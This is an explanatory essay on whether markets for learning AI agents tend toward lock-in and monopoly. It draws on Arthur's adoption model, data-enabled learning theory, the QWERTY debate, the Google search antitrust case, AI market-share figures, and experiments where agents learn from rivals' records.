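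Capacity limits can break up even extreme concentration. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language models choosing freight carriers all picked the same one on the first day. The models' shared preferences caused this crowding, not past success, since no carrier had a track record yet. Once that carrier was full, the excess demand spread to others within days, and carriers without ratings got work. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found similar crowding in markets for expert services, where single experts attracted most of the GPT-5.1 customers, far more than in comparable data on people.

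Redistribution may also help. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) reports on a working system with 22 seats, where the top four once had a combined share of 97.2 percent. A few days later, the Gini coefficient was about 0.75 for a raw count of activity but 0.58 for a measure evened out by taxes and refunds. The sample is too small to be sure of the difference.

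One version of AI-Work comes close to a test of experiential memory. Its agents decode messages in a secret alphabet, and they learn and store one more letter with every paid job. An agent that wins three jobs learns three letters, while one that bids and wins nothing learns only one, so winners learn more than losers. The lead can't last, because the alphabet is finite. But researchers could give the agents something larger to learn, then erase the leader's stored knowledge halfway through and leave its rating unchanged. If it kept winning, its position would depend on its reputation rather than its memory.

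## Increasing returns in economic theory

A product has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable, or cheaper to provide, as more people use it. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page, the economist Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that a market for such products would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". Later economists found that this requires a lead large enough to outweigh customers' own preferences, and learning that doesn't run out too soon. A rival that starts behind but can eventually learn more may still win, if it can afford to lose money first.

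### Arthur's adoption model

Arthur set out his best-known model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order, choose a technology and keep it. Adopters are of two types, with opposite preferences, and each technology improves as more of them adopt it.

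Suppose the technologies are agents A and B. If the two were equally experienced, half the clients would get $99 a year more from A, perhaps because of the file formats they use, and the other half would get $99 a year more from B. Each client an agent already has makes it worth another $10 a year to the next client.

At first, all clients pick the agent that suits them, so A's lead rises or falls by one each time, as if by the toss of a coin. But once A is ten clients ahead, its extra experience is worth $100, and even a client who would naturally prefer B chooses A. So does every client after that. The market locks in when the lead exceeds

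preference gap / benefit per adopter

which is 99/10, or 9.9 clients. In the urn models, the trailing agent nearly always has some chance of winning the next job. Here its chance drops to zero at a particular moment.

A fair random walk takes L² steps on average to reach a lead of L in either direction, so this market locks in after an average of 100 clients. About 3 percent of such markets have not locked in after 300. Doubling the benefit each client adds, from $10 to $20, halves the required lead to five and cuts the average to a quarter, or 25 clients.

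If agents A and B start level, each has an even chance of winning. If A already has five clients when B arrives, A's chance rises to 75 percent. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for unequal arrivals, which puts A's chance at 88 percent if there is no head start but 55 percent of clients naturally prefer A. A also gains if its natural clients have stronger preferences than B's. If they prefer A by $199 and B's prefer B by only $99, A needs a lead of ten clients to lock in the market and B needs 20, so A wins two times out of three.

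An agent that would have become better can still lose permanently. Suppose all clients are alike and A is slightly better at the start. The first client chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and B never gets a client even if it would have improved twice as fast. Arthur adds that small subsidies stop working once the market has locked in. In the example, a subsidy of just over $1 at the moment of lock-in would win the next client who naturally prefers B. Forty clients later, the subsidy would have to be just over $401.

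Both agents can survive if the benefits of use level off. Suppose only an agent's first 30 clients make it better. A can then lock in the market only while B has 20 clients or fewer, because after that A can never be $99 ahead. If experience adds less than $99 in total, no lead is large enough to lock in the market. The learning curves in *EdgeBench* flattened within hours, so benefits that level off may be the more realistic case for an agent working on one kind of task.

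In Arthur's deliberately simple model, nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can cut the price of the one that is behind, and no new technology arrives later. Agent B, however, has an owner who can cut its price, and a better AI model might arrive later.

### Learning by doing, and forgetting

Economists speak of learning by doing when a firm's costs fall as its total past output grows. Michael Spence argued in 1981 that this protects early entrants most when learning is moderately fast, because a head start is worth little when learning is very slow, and rivals soon catch up when it is very fast.

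In 1994 Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan added price competition. Two firms sell to one buyer at a time, and each sale lowers the seller's future costs through learning, so both firms cut their prices to win sales. They called it "increasing dominance" when the leader is more likely than the follower to make the next sale, and "increasing increasing dominance" when that probability rises with the size of the lead. They proved that both hold if firms care very little or very much about future profits. For cases in between, they found examples in which the follower undercuts the leader and is more likely to make the sale.

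David Besanko and three colleagues let the firms forget as well, in a 2010 article. A firm with e units of know-how loses one of them in each period with probability

1 − (1 − d)^e

so with d = 0.05, a firm with one unit has a 5 percent risk of losing it and a firm with 20 units has a 64 percent risk of losing one. One might expect this to help followers, since the leader has more to forget. But if forgetting is weak, both firms eventually learn all there is to learn and the gap closes by itself. If forgetting is strong, neither firm gets far enough ahead for a gap to open. At moderate rates a gap can open and then last, because a follower that sells little forgets what it knew.

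Moderate forgetting may describe AI agents fairly well, since many of them lost skills in the tests by Yang and colleagues. An agent's owner can restore a saved copy of its notes, an option a factory doesn't have when its skilled workers leave. Restoring them doesn't help if the current notes are intact but out of date.

### Learning from customers

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, study firms that use customer data to improve the product instead of lowering its cost. They distinguish two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, each customer's data improves the product for everyone, as when Google Maps predicts traffic better because more drivers use it. In within-user learning, a customer's data improves the product only for that customer, as when a Nest thermostat learns what temperature a household likes.

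Agent A's note about splitting large files makes it better for every client, including new ones. Its note about one client's date format helps only that client, who would have to teach Agent B the same format after switching. If A had only client-specific notes, it would tend to keep its existing clients but have no advantage in competing for new ones.

In the across-user model, two firms compete on price in every period and the winner serves all customers. Let f(N) be the value that a firm's product has gained from N periods of sales, and let δ be the weight that firms put on the next period's profit relative to this period's, between 0 and 1. If the firm wins every period from now on, the weighted average of its learned value is

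W = (1 − δ) · (f(N) + δ·f(N + 1) + δ²·f(N + 2) + …)

If the two products are otherwise equally good, the firm with the higher W wins now and in every later period. The outcome depends on how much each firm has learned and how much it can still learn, and the latter can matter more.

Suppose A's experience is worth $10 per period to a client and A has nothing left to learn. B starts from zero but gains $1 of value in each period it wins, up to $15. With δ = 0.9, W is 10 for A and about 7.1 for B, so A keeps the market. With δ = 0.95, B's W rises to 10.2 and B takes over. B has to sell $10 below cost in the first period, $9 below in the second and so on, losing $55 per client before it breaks even. It later earns $5 per client per period. The model puts no limit on these early losses, but a real start-up might run out of money.

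If both firms have the same learning curve, the leader wins, and each win adds to its advantage. Hagiu and Wright show that the advantage is larger when the leader has served more customers, learns more from each one, and can keep learning longer. An improvement that adds the same value to both products doesn't change the advantage.

A lead of a given size is worth less near the end of the learning curve. Suppose both products gain $1 per period up to $20, with δ = 0.9, and A is five periods ahead. The table shows how much better B's product would have to be, apart from learning, for B to win.

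| Periods A has won | Periods B has won | Advantage B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | $3.71 |
| 15 | 10 | $2.82 |
| 20 | 15 | $1.31 |

The opposite can happen at the start of the curve. If two agents need a minimum amount of data before they improve at all, a new technique that brings both closer to that minimum favors the one that is already closer. The same advance in AI could therefore strengthen a leader in a new line of work and weaken a leader in an old one.

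In these basic versions of the model, the winning firm always creates more total value than its rival, so its dominance isn't wasteful. But customers may not gain much, because the winner has to offer them only slightly more than the loser and keeps the rest of the value from its learning. Forcing the leader to share its data can help customers by making its rival stronger. Hagiu and Wright find that it can also hurt customers, because an entrant that expects to receive the data soon has less reason to sell below cost now.

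The same condition decides who wins when all learning is within-user, but the winner earns less. Customers who think ahead know that they will depend more on the firm as it learns about them, so they demand a lower price at the start. A client who lets A learn its bookkeeping habits without considering what A might charge in two years gets no such discount.

### Network effects and switching costs

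A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, which is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it. A switching cost is what a customer gives up by changing supplier. Within-user learning creates a switching cost that grows with use, but no network effect, because no user benefits from what an agent knows about another.

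Across-user learning looks more like a network effect, but its benefits don't depend on other users staying. A telephone is useless once everyone else gives theirs up, whereas A could still use its note on splitting large files if all its other clients left, at least until the note went out of date. Clients who can switch freely also don't need to guess what others will do, because they can hire the better agent this month and change next month.

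Hagiu and Wright's most surprising result is that the two kinds of learning together create a network effect, even if the product is free and users can leave at any time. A new client knows that it will be worse off if it later leaves an agent that has learned its business. It therefore wants to start with the agent that will improve most, which is the one that other clients will choose. On this reasoning, Google's search engine probably has a network effect, although anyone can try Bing for free. An agent that improves while clients are using it can have one too.

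Clients' beliefs then matter, because if everyone expects A to win, clients may choose A even though they would all be better off with B. In Hagiu and Wright's model of learning during use, such beliefs hurt B as much as if it were always one period further behind in its learning. When the learning curve flattens, as it usually does, this hurts a newcomer more than a rival that has nearly finished learning. Still, Hagiu and Wright judge in *Data-enabled learning* that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to cause lock-in.

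### The QWERTY dispute

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in, though Arthur had told much the same story two years earlier. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys to stop his machine from jamming. Typists learned this layout, employers bought machines that typists could use, and schools taught what employers had bought. The Dvorak keyboard of 1932 was reportedly 35 percent faster but never caught on. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of work.

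Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed these facts in a 1990 article, "The Fable of the Keys". They argued that the Navy's test was poorly controlled and that August Dvorak had probably been involved in it. They preferred a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration, in which typists needed more than 25 days of training on the Dvorak keyboard to regain their old speed. With further practice, typists who had stayed with QWERTY then improved more than those who had switched. Dvorak's supporters have accused the researcher who ran that test of bias. The evidence that QWERTY causes a large loss is weak, but David's account of how typists and employers kept each other on one layout could be right even if the loss is small.

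In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees:

- **First degree:** early events decided the outcome, but it is as good as the alternatives. Driving on the left instead of the right is a typical case.
- **Second degree:** the outcome turns out to be worse than an alternative, but people chose sensibly given what they knew, and changing now would cost more than it is worth.
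- **Third degree:** the outcome is worse than an alternative that people could have recognised and reached at an acceptable cost, and they failed to do so.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only the third degree is a market failure, and that convincing examples are rare.

The figures from Arthur's model can show what a third-degree case would require. Suppose A has 100 clients and B has none, and B would be worth $200 a year more than A to every client if both had the same experience. A's experience is worth $1,000 a year to each client, so the first to leave would give up $800 a year. If all 100 moved together, they would lose $80,000 in the first year while B learned from them, then gain $20,000 in each later year and break even after five years.

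If better models will replace both agents in three years, the clients should stay with A, and the case is second degree at most. If the agents will be used for ten years, moving to B would leave the clients $100,000 better off in total, but no client would go first. This could be third degree if someone can tell in advance that B is better.

But B's owner could also solve the problem by giving each client an $800 discount in the first year and charging more later. The case is third degree only if something prevents this. The owner may be unable to raise the money, or may expect rivals to copy B's lessons as soon as the owner has paid for them. Without such an obstacle, the efficiency argument for intervention is weak, however large A's market share is.

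Liebowitz and Margolis's test measures only waste. If agent A beats an equally good agent B by luck, the case is first degree, even though A's owner may end up with nearly all the profit and considerable power over clients. Someone who worries about AI agents because of that concentration of profit and power could accept everything Liebowitz and Margolis say about keyboards and still want to act.

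### When quality falls with use

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, changes Arthur's model so that quality can fall as adoption grows. The adopters are people who decide whether to hand work to AI without checking it. The value of doing so when n people already do is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

where P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort involved, and r is the benefit of doing what others do. Hila expects quality to rise at first, then fall beyond some threshold as unchecked errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. People keep delegating because it would put them at a disadvantage to stop alone. Hila offers no data, so this is a possibility that still needs testing.

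The outcome for two competing agents depends on which effect is larger. Suppose clients again have a preference gap of $99, and each new client adds $10 of benefit to an agent but lowers the quality of its work by $6. Each client still makes the agent $4 more attractive, so the market locks in at a lead of 25 clients instead of ten. Reaching that lead takes 625 clients on average, and quality falls throughout. If each client lowers quality by $12, popularity makes an agent less attractive, so clients turn to the less popular agent once the lead gets too large, and the two end up with roughly equal shares.

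The outcome is worse if quality starts to fall only after lock-in. Suppose each new client makes A $10 more attractive until it leads by 1,000 clients, and each one after that makes it $2 less attractive. B's natural clients will still choose A until its advantage of $9,901 is gone. A would therefore take on almost 5,000 more clients before anyone chose B, serving each slightly worse than the last.

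## Concentration in search, social media and AI markets

Google has handled about 90% of the world's web searches since 2010, and some commentators expect the market for AI agents to become similarly concentrated. Experiments suggest that Google's store of user data explains little of its lead over Bing, its nearest rival. Default settings explain more, largely because they keep people from trying Bing. But leaders in social networking and web browsers that once looked just as secure lost their position within a few years, and the leader in the business market for AI models has already changed once.

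### Google's share of search

Google's yearly share of worldwide search has stayed between 89.81 and 92.63 percent since 2010, according to *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)*, which averages monthly figures from the web traffic firm StatCounter. In the first nine months of 2026, Google had 90.42 percent and Microsoft's Bing had 4.85 percent, which gives an HHI of about 8,200. Google's share in the United States is lower, at 84 percent, according to Search Engine Journal, which also uses StatCounter.

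Google has long dominated search, but its lead hasn't grown since 2010. Its share looks more like a color's share in a Pólya urn after many draws, when it hardly changes, than like a share still heading for 100 percent.

StatCounter compares search engines only with each other, so its figures exclude questions people ask chatbots. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). Google could therefore keep 90 percent of web search even as people move from web search to chatbots.

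### How much more data helps

Every search produces data, because the engine sees which result the user clicks. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) tested how much this data affects the quality of results, working with Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. They drew 5,000 queries from one week in April 2020 and had Cliqz answer each one using 12 different amounts of its past user data, from 0.1 to 100 percent, with the same algorithm. For 493 of the queries, human judges rated the results produced with five of these amounts of data, alongside Google's and Bing's results, without knowing which engine they came from.

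For the most popular 5 percent of queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and by then they were about as good as Google's. For the other 95 percent, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. People typed each of these rarer queries only about once a week, but together they made up 74 percent of all searches.

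Something similar may hold for agents A and B. B will soon encounter all the common spreadsheet formats, so A's extra month should matter most for the rare ones. How long A's lead lasts may then depend on how much of the work involves rare formats.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. The click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches, so each doubling of searches raised it by about the same amount. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, but call this estimate speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and uses only new queries.

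The two studies are more compatible than they first seem. By the formula in the Bing study, doubling Bing's data would raise its click rate by about 0.6 percentage points, while an engine with a thousandth of Bing's data would have a click rate of only about 19 percent. Google's data would therefore help Bing only a little but could help an entrant the size of Cliqz a lot. Even so, Klein and colleagues think sharing data is probably not enough to restore competition, and their experiment can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with all of Google's data.

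### Paying people to use Bing

Allcott and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the other explanations for Google's share, namely defaults, habit and quality. They recruited 2,354 people who search the web on desktop computers, 96 percent of whom mostly used Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension.

In one study, some Google users had to choose a default search engine, and only 1.2 percent switched to Bing. The researchers offered others $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then had them choose too. At the end of the study, 22 percent of this second group were using Bing, compared with 2.5 percent of those who had chosen without trying it. When asked why, 66 percent of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Bing users who tried Google showed no such change of mind, probably because they already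 knew what Google was like.

A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back. Four weeks later, 40 percent of the group's searches still went to Bing. Of the people who kept Bing, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing.

Many people have only a weak preference for one search engine over another. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31 percent. But offering $25 raised it only to 74 percent, so about a quarter of them had a strong preference for Google.

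The researchers then used these results in a model of US desktop search to estimate the effects of various changes. The last column shows the gain or loss to the average user.

| Change | Google's share (%) | Dollars per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 0 |
| Everyone chooses actively | 89.1 | +5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7 | +0.32 |
| Both of these | 75.8 | +5.92 |
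| Chrome users see a choice screen | 87.6 | +0.07 |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.1 | −72.93 |
| Bing is the default, then users choose | 74.1 | +0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9 | +0.01 |

Making people choose a search engine does not by itself change Google's share, because most people who have never tried Bing would pick Google anyway. Correcting their beliefs about Bing lowers Google's share, but some of them would still be too inattentive to switch. Google's share falls the most when both the mistaken beliefs and the inattention are addressed.

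This comes close to the test for lock-in, which is to remove the original cause and see what remains. If users had perfect knowledge and attention, Google would still have about three-quarters of the market. So frictions account for about 13 of its 89 percentage points, and the rest reflects what people prefer, though Google's size may partly explain that preference. The estimate for shared data covers only searches and clicks, not whatever Google has built with two decades of advertising revenue. The participants were also paid survey-takers on desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones.

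The experiment can also be used to estimate b in the earlier formula g = b × s, where b measures how much experience improves quality and s measures how strongly customers favour quality. If doubling Bing's data raises its click rate from 23.5 to about 24.1 percent, b is about 0.04. Learning alone could then produce a monopoly only if s were above roughly 27.

The researchers tested how much users care about quality by having the browser extension reverse the order of Bing's results for some of the people they paid to use Bing. Clicks on the top link fell by nearly two-thirds, but Bing's share afterwards fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, and a true drop of more than about 9 points is unlikely. Even a 9-point drop would put s below 1.

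Clicks are a crude measure of quality, and people may react more over years than over weeks, but the gap between 1 and 27 is large. If past success keeps bringing Google new searches, it seems to do so mainly through defaults and reputation (the r in the fuller formula), not because Google learns more from each search than Bing does.

### The US case against Google

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over the contracts that make it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google pays about $26 billion a year for these defaults. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google was a monopolist and issued his opinion on remedies on 2 September 2025 (Badini 2025, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*).

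Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) describes the limits he put on Google's contracts as modest. Google may no longer sign exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or AI app, but it can still pay to be the default. It must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The final judgment came in December 2025 and runs for six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

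The contract rules took effect on 3 February 2026. Data sharing is taking longer because a technical committee must first help set security standards and approve the recipients. In May 2026, the committee was still choosing its last two members. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the first competitors were expected to receive data in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest, more than six years after the case began.

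Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly ruling, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers want to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google could otherwise reinvest its past gains, because it would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

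If the Bing experiment is a good guide, the dispute over payments matters more than the shared data, at least for Bing. A ban on Google's payments would probably let Bing buy the default position, and many people would then try Bing for the first time. But the table above suggests that the average user would be $73 a year worse off, because many who strongly prefer Google would never get round to switching back. Making Bing the default for a while and then asking people to choose would avoid nearly all of that loss.

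### Leaders that fell

Google was a latecomer to search. AltaVista launched in 1995, three years before Google, and Yahoo led the market in the early 2000s, according to Tooltester. From 2000 to 2004, Yahoo used Google's results on its own search page, which sent its users' searches to the company that later replaced it as market leader.

By one count, the social network MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in mid-2006. Facebook opened to the general public that September and passed MySpace in US visitors in May 2009. News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011. The network effect, in which people join the site their friends use, didn't protect MySpace because people could join Facebook without leaving MySpace. Most of the people who would eventually use a social network had also not yet joined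 one, so MySpace's large lead over its 2006 rivals was small compared with the 2009 market.

Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 95 percent of web browsing around 2003. It came with nearly every Windows computer, which gave it the kind of default position that Google now pays for. Microsoft took more than five years to follow version 6 with version 7. Firefox began taking users from it in 2004, and Google's Chrome, released in September 2008, overtook it in May 2012, according to StatCounter. Chrome later took most of the market, so browsing is still concentrated, but under a different company.

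Such turnover can also defeat a monopoly case. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not shown that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, holds a monopoly, largely because so many people now spend their time on TikTok and YouTube. The agency is trying to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. US enforcers have so far lost all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

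Google alone is poor evidence of how long dominance usually lasts, because it is the leader that lasted. Suppose ten markets each have a dominant firm, and each firm has a 10 percent chance of losing its position in any given year. After 16 years, about two of the ten will still lead. Studying only those two would suggest that dominance is permanent, although half of all such leads end within seven years. Studying only MySpace and Internet Explorer, which both lost their leads, would be just as misleading because it would make dominance seem too fragile. A fair test would list every dominant firm at some early date, say 2005, and follow all of them.

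### AI models and agents in late 2026

The leading supplier of AI models to businesses has already changed. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent. Menlo has an interest in this result because it has invested in Anthropic, and the figures are a year old. But if they are roughly right, the early leader lost nearly half its share in two years. The three companies' shares alone give an HHI of about 2,700 in 2023 and 2,800 in 2025, so concentration hardly changed even though the leader did.

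Many companies also use several suppliers at once. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models rose from 68 to 81 percent. The numbers appear to come from a survey by another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, that counted models in testing as well as in regular use. A company that gives one supplier 95 percent of its work and tests two others would therefore count. The trend is better evidence of how easily companies could switch than of how evenly they divide their spending.

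AI model prices have fallen steeply, which suggests that early leaders couldn't charge whatever they liked. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens (short pieces of text) for GPT-4 in March 2023, and $10 for the stronger GPT-4o by August 2024. Falling costs explain some of this drop, so lower prices alone don't prove competition. Messer argues that the leading laboratories still charge far more than their shrinking lead over open models justifies, and that they will try to keep customers through inertia instead.

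Consumers rarely compare models as a business would, and most of them encounter AI through a product they already use. Colorlib, which collects statistics from other sources, lists 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and 1 billion users for AI Mode, a chatbot that Google added to its search page in 2025. Both figures are hard to check, and the second may include many people who tried AI Mode only because it was on the search page. Even so, a product that can get anywhere near ChatGPT's audience that quickly has an advantage largely unrelated to learning from experience.

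### Three forecasts of the agent market

The argument that personal agents will become a monopoly also rests on control of distribution. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarises a November report by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released agents that can act for ordinary consumers. Colville argues that each company wants its agent to become the single interface through which people shop, travel, read the news and deal with the government. Google, Meta and Microsoft can connect their agents to email, browsers, phones and office software they already control. An accompanying chart shows 29 products for Google's assistant and 18 for Microsoft's.

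Colville expects a dominant agent to charge merchants high commissions, favour companies that pay, and set prices using what it knows about each user. It could also influence which news people see.

Colville's argument is stronger on what a monopolist could do than on whether one will emerge. Six large companies are competing now, and Colville accepts that the risks are lower if people can easily change agents. Evidence from search partly supports the argument, because a default can keep people from finding out that a rival is as good. But Internet Explorer lost its dominance even though it was the default browser on Windows.

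*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) argues that the structure of the AI market is unsettled and depends on how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Combining these two factors gives four scenarios.

| | Low capital needs | High capital needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Interchangeable models** | "Generic AI": models become cheap, and applications and distribution capture the value | "Brent Crude AI": models are alike, but only a few very large companies can make them |
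| **Distinct models** | "Specialized Frontiers": different companies lead in different fields | "Big AI": a few giants stay ahead of everyone else |

According to Gahntz, only the "Big AI" scenario would justify the leading AI laboratories' current valuations. All four scenarios carry some risk of excessive concentration, but in different parts of the industry, and chipmakers and providers of computing power do well in every one.

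Gahntz's scenarios are about models, but agents that learn from experience could move the market from one scenario to another. Two agents on the same model stop being interchangeable once one has learned a client's accounts and the other hasn't. If such knowledge is mostly specific to a field or a client, the market would look like "Specialized Frontiers", with many local leaders. If what an agent learns from one client helps with all the others, and practice is expensive, the market would look more like "Big AI". On this reading, Colville describes one possible outcome, and could be right about distribution even if models are cheap and interchangeable.

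A crash could also concentrate the AI market. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like the railroad busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railroads with about a quarter of US track went into receivership, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan merged many of them into larger systems.

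The market can become more concentrated even if no agent improves. Suppose five AI companies have 20 percent of the market each, for an HHI of 2,000. If two run out of money and the richest of the others buys both, the shares become 60, 20 and 20 percent and the HHI rises to 4,400. The buyer would also get the failed companies' records of past work, which might create a lead in skill where none existed. The outcome depends on which companies have other income when investment stops, and that favours the same companies that control distribution.

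MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* reports the opposite forecast from Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab. He compares today's AI to the era of mainframe computers and expects cheaper computing to give everyone their own agents, as it once gave them personal computers. Raskar leads a project to build open standards for such agents, partly to act before a few companies make openness impossible. So he too seems to think concentration is a real possibility.

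### Whether stored memory keeps customers

This evidence does not directly measure whether customers stay with an agent because it remembers them, which is the mechanism that matters most for agents A and B. Commentators often assume that they will, but market shares can't separate the effect of memory from the effects of default settings, price and the quality of the work.

Evidence from search can't settle the question either. In the Bing experiment, the estimated cost of switching was less than one cent per two weeks, presumably because a search engine holds little that its users would miss. An agent that has handled someone's travel, bills and correspondence for a year holds much more.

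Business software is a closer comparison. Messer describes how Oracle encouraged companies to write their procedures in PL/SQL, a language that only its own databases could run. After some years, customers had written so many useful procedures that leaving Oracle meant rewriting a lot of code, even if another database was just as good. The risk of lock-in may be lower with AI agents, because many keep their notes in ordinary language, which a rival agent can read if the customer can export them.

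An experiment like the one with Bing could measure how much an agent's memory keeps users from switching. Researchers would pay regular users of one personal agent to switch to another for two weeks, and give a random half of them a copy of the first agent's memory to load into the second. If many more people in that half stayed with the new agent afterward, memory would be a large part of what had kept them with the old one. If the copies made no difference, something other than memory would have to be what kept them there.

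## How followers and latecomers catch up

A rival with a copy of agent A's notes could catch up quickly, but A's owner has little reason to hand them over. Followers can instead study the leader's public record, train a model on its outputs, build on openly released models, or move first to a new method that makes the leader's experience obsolete. In experiments, some agents learned a lot from rivals' records while others did worse after reading them. Openly released models now trail the best closed ones by about three months, but downloading one doesn't give agent B anything that A has learned from its own clients.

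### How much experience has to leak

Spillover occurs when rivals learn from an agent's experience. Suppose an agent learns one lesson from each job it does, and its rival learns a fraction σ of a lesson from the same job. If agent A wins 80 percent of the jobs and agent B wins the rest, A gains an average of 0.8 + 0.2σ lessons per job and B gains 0.2 + 0.8σ. Without spillover, A gains four times as much experience as B. The ratio falls to 2.1 if σ is 0.25, and to 1.5 if σ is 0.5.

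Spillover can also prevent the monopoly that the urn models predict when g, the strength of feedback from past wins, is above 1. Suppose A has slightly more than half of all experience. Its lead in new jobs is then g times its lead in experience, but only (1 − σ)/(1 + σ) of that lead in jobs turns into a lead in new experience. A's share of experience therefore falls back towards half whenever

g < (1 + σ)/(1 − σ)

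A spillover of about 5 percent is enough when g = 1.1, just over 20 percent when g = 1.5, and about a third when g = 2. So B doesn't have to learn nearly as much from A's jobs as A does. But the formula covers only advantages that come from experience. It doesn't apply if clients prefer A for its long track record, which B can't copy.

### Learning from rivals' records

*SAGE* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents learn from each other's public records. Five agents, each on a different company's model, worked through several rounds of the same task and could read what the others had done. For comparison, each agent also worked alone, seeing only its own records, with as many attempts as all five had made together. This comparison shows whether an agent learns more from its rivals' attempts than from the same number of extra attempts of its own.

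In DrugWars, a trading game, players have 30 days to make money as prices change. The agents on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 did better with access to rivals' records, but the agent on Kimi-K2.5, which did best of all when it worked alone, did worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that an agent stuck on a few strategies can find better ones in its rivals' records, while an agent that already plays well may only get distracted. If so, the leader could easily undo part of this catching up by no longer reading rivals' records.

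On a machine-learning research task, no agent clearly gained or lost. That result is weak evidence, because the researchers had the resources for only one such task, and two of the competing models also served as judges.

Public records may also expose a leader's weaknesses. In the board game Splendor, the DeepSeek agent got better at beating the agent that ran on ByteDance's Doubao model. When the researchers replaced Doubao with other models but kept its name and public history, DeepSeek's advantage shrank, so DeepSeek had probably learned Doubao's habits. The evidence covers only one pair of agents, and Pan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion in their abstract.

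The researchers also varied what agents could see from earlier rounds of the trading game. The averages and Gini coefficients here come from the five agents' individual scores.

| What agents could see | Average score | Lowest | Highest | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.2 | 15.4 | 48.3 | 0.27 |
| A written summary | 33.0 | 16.1 | 74.0 | 0.33 |
| All records and rankings | 38.6 | 8.7 | 92.9 | 0.41 |
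| Rankings and scores only | 43.4 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 0.29 |
| The last winner's record only | 55.4 | 6.5 | 126.7 | 0.37 |

One good example raised the average more than the full record did, and three of the five agents did better with it. Pan and colleagues argue that the full record also contains failures and irrelevant detail, which an agent has to filter out, while a summary can omit details the agent needs to act.

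But sharing records did not bring the agents closer together. Inequality was lowest when they saw no history, and Gemini, which had the highest score without any history, gained most from seeing the winner's record. Shared records seem to help whichever agent can use them best, which may be the leader. The individual scores are noisy, though. DeepSeek did worse with the full record than with none, even though it had gained from rivals' records in the main comparison.

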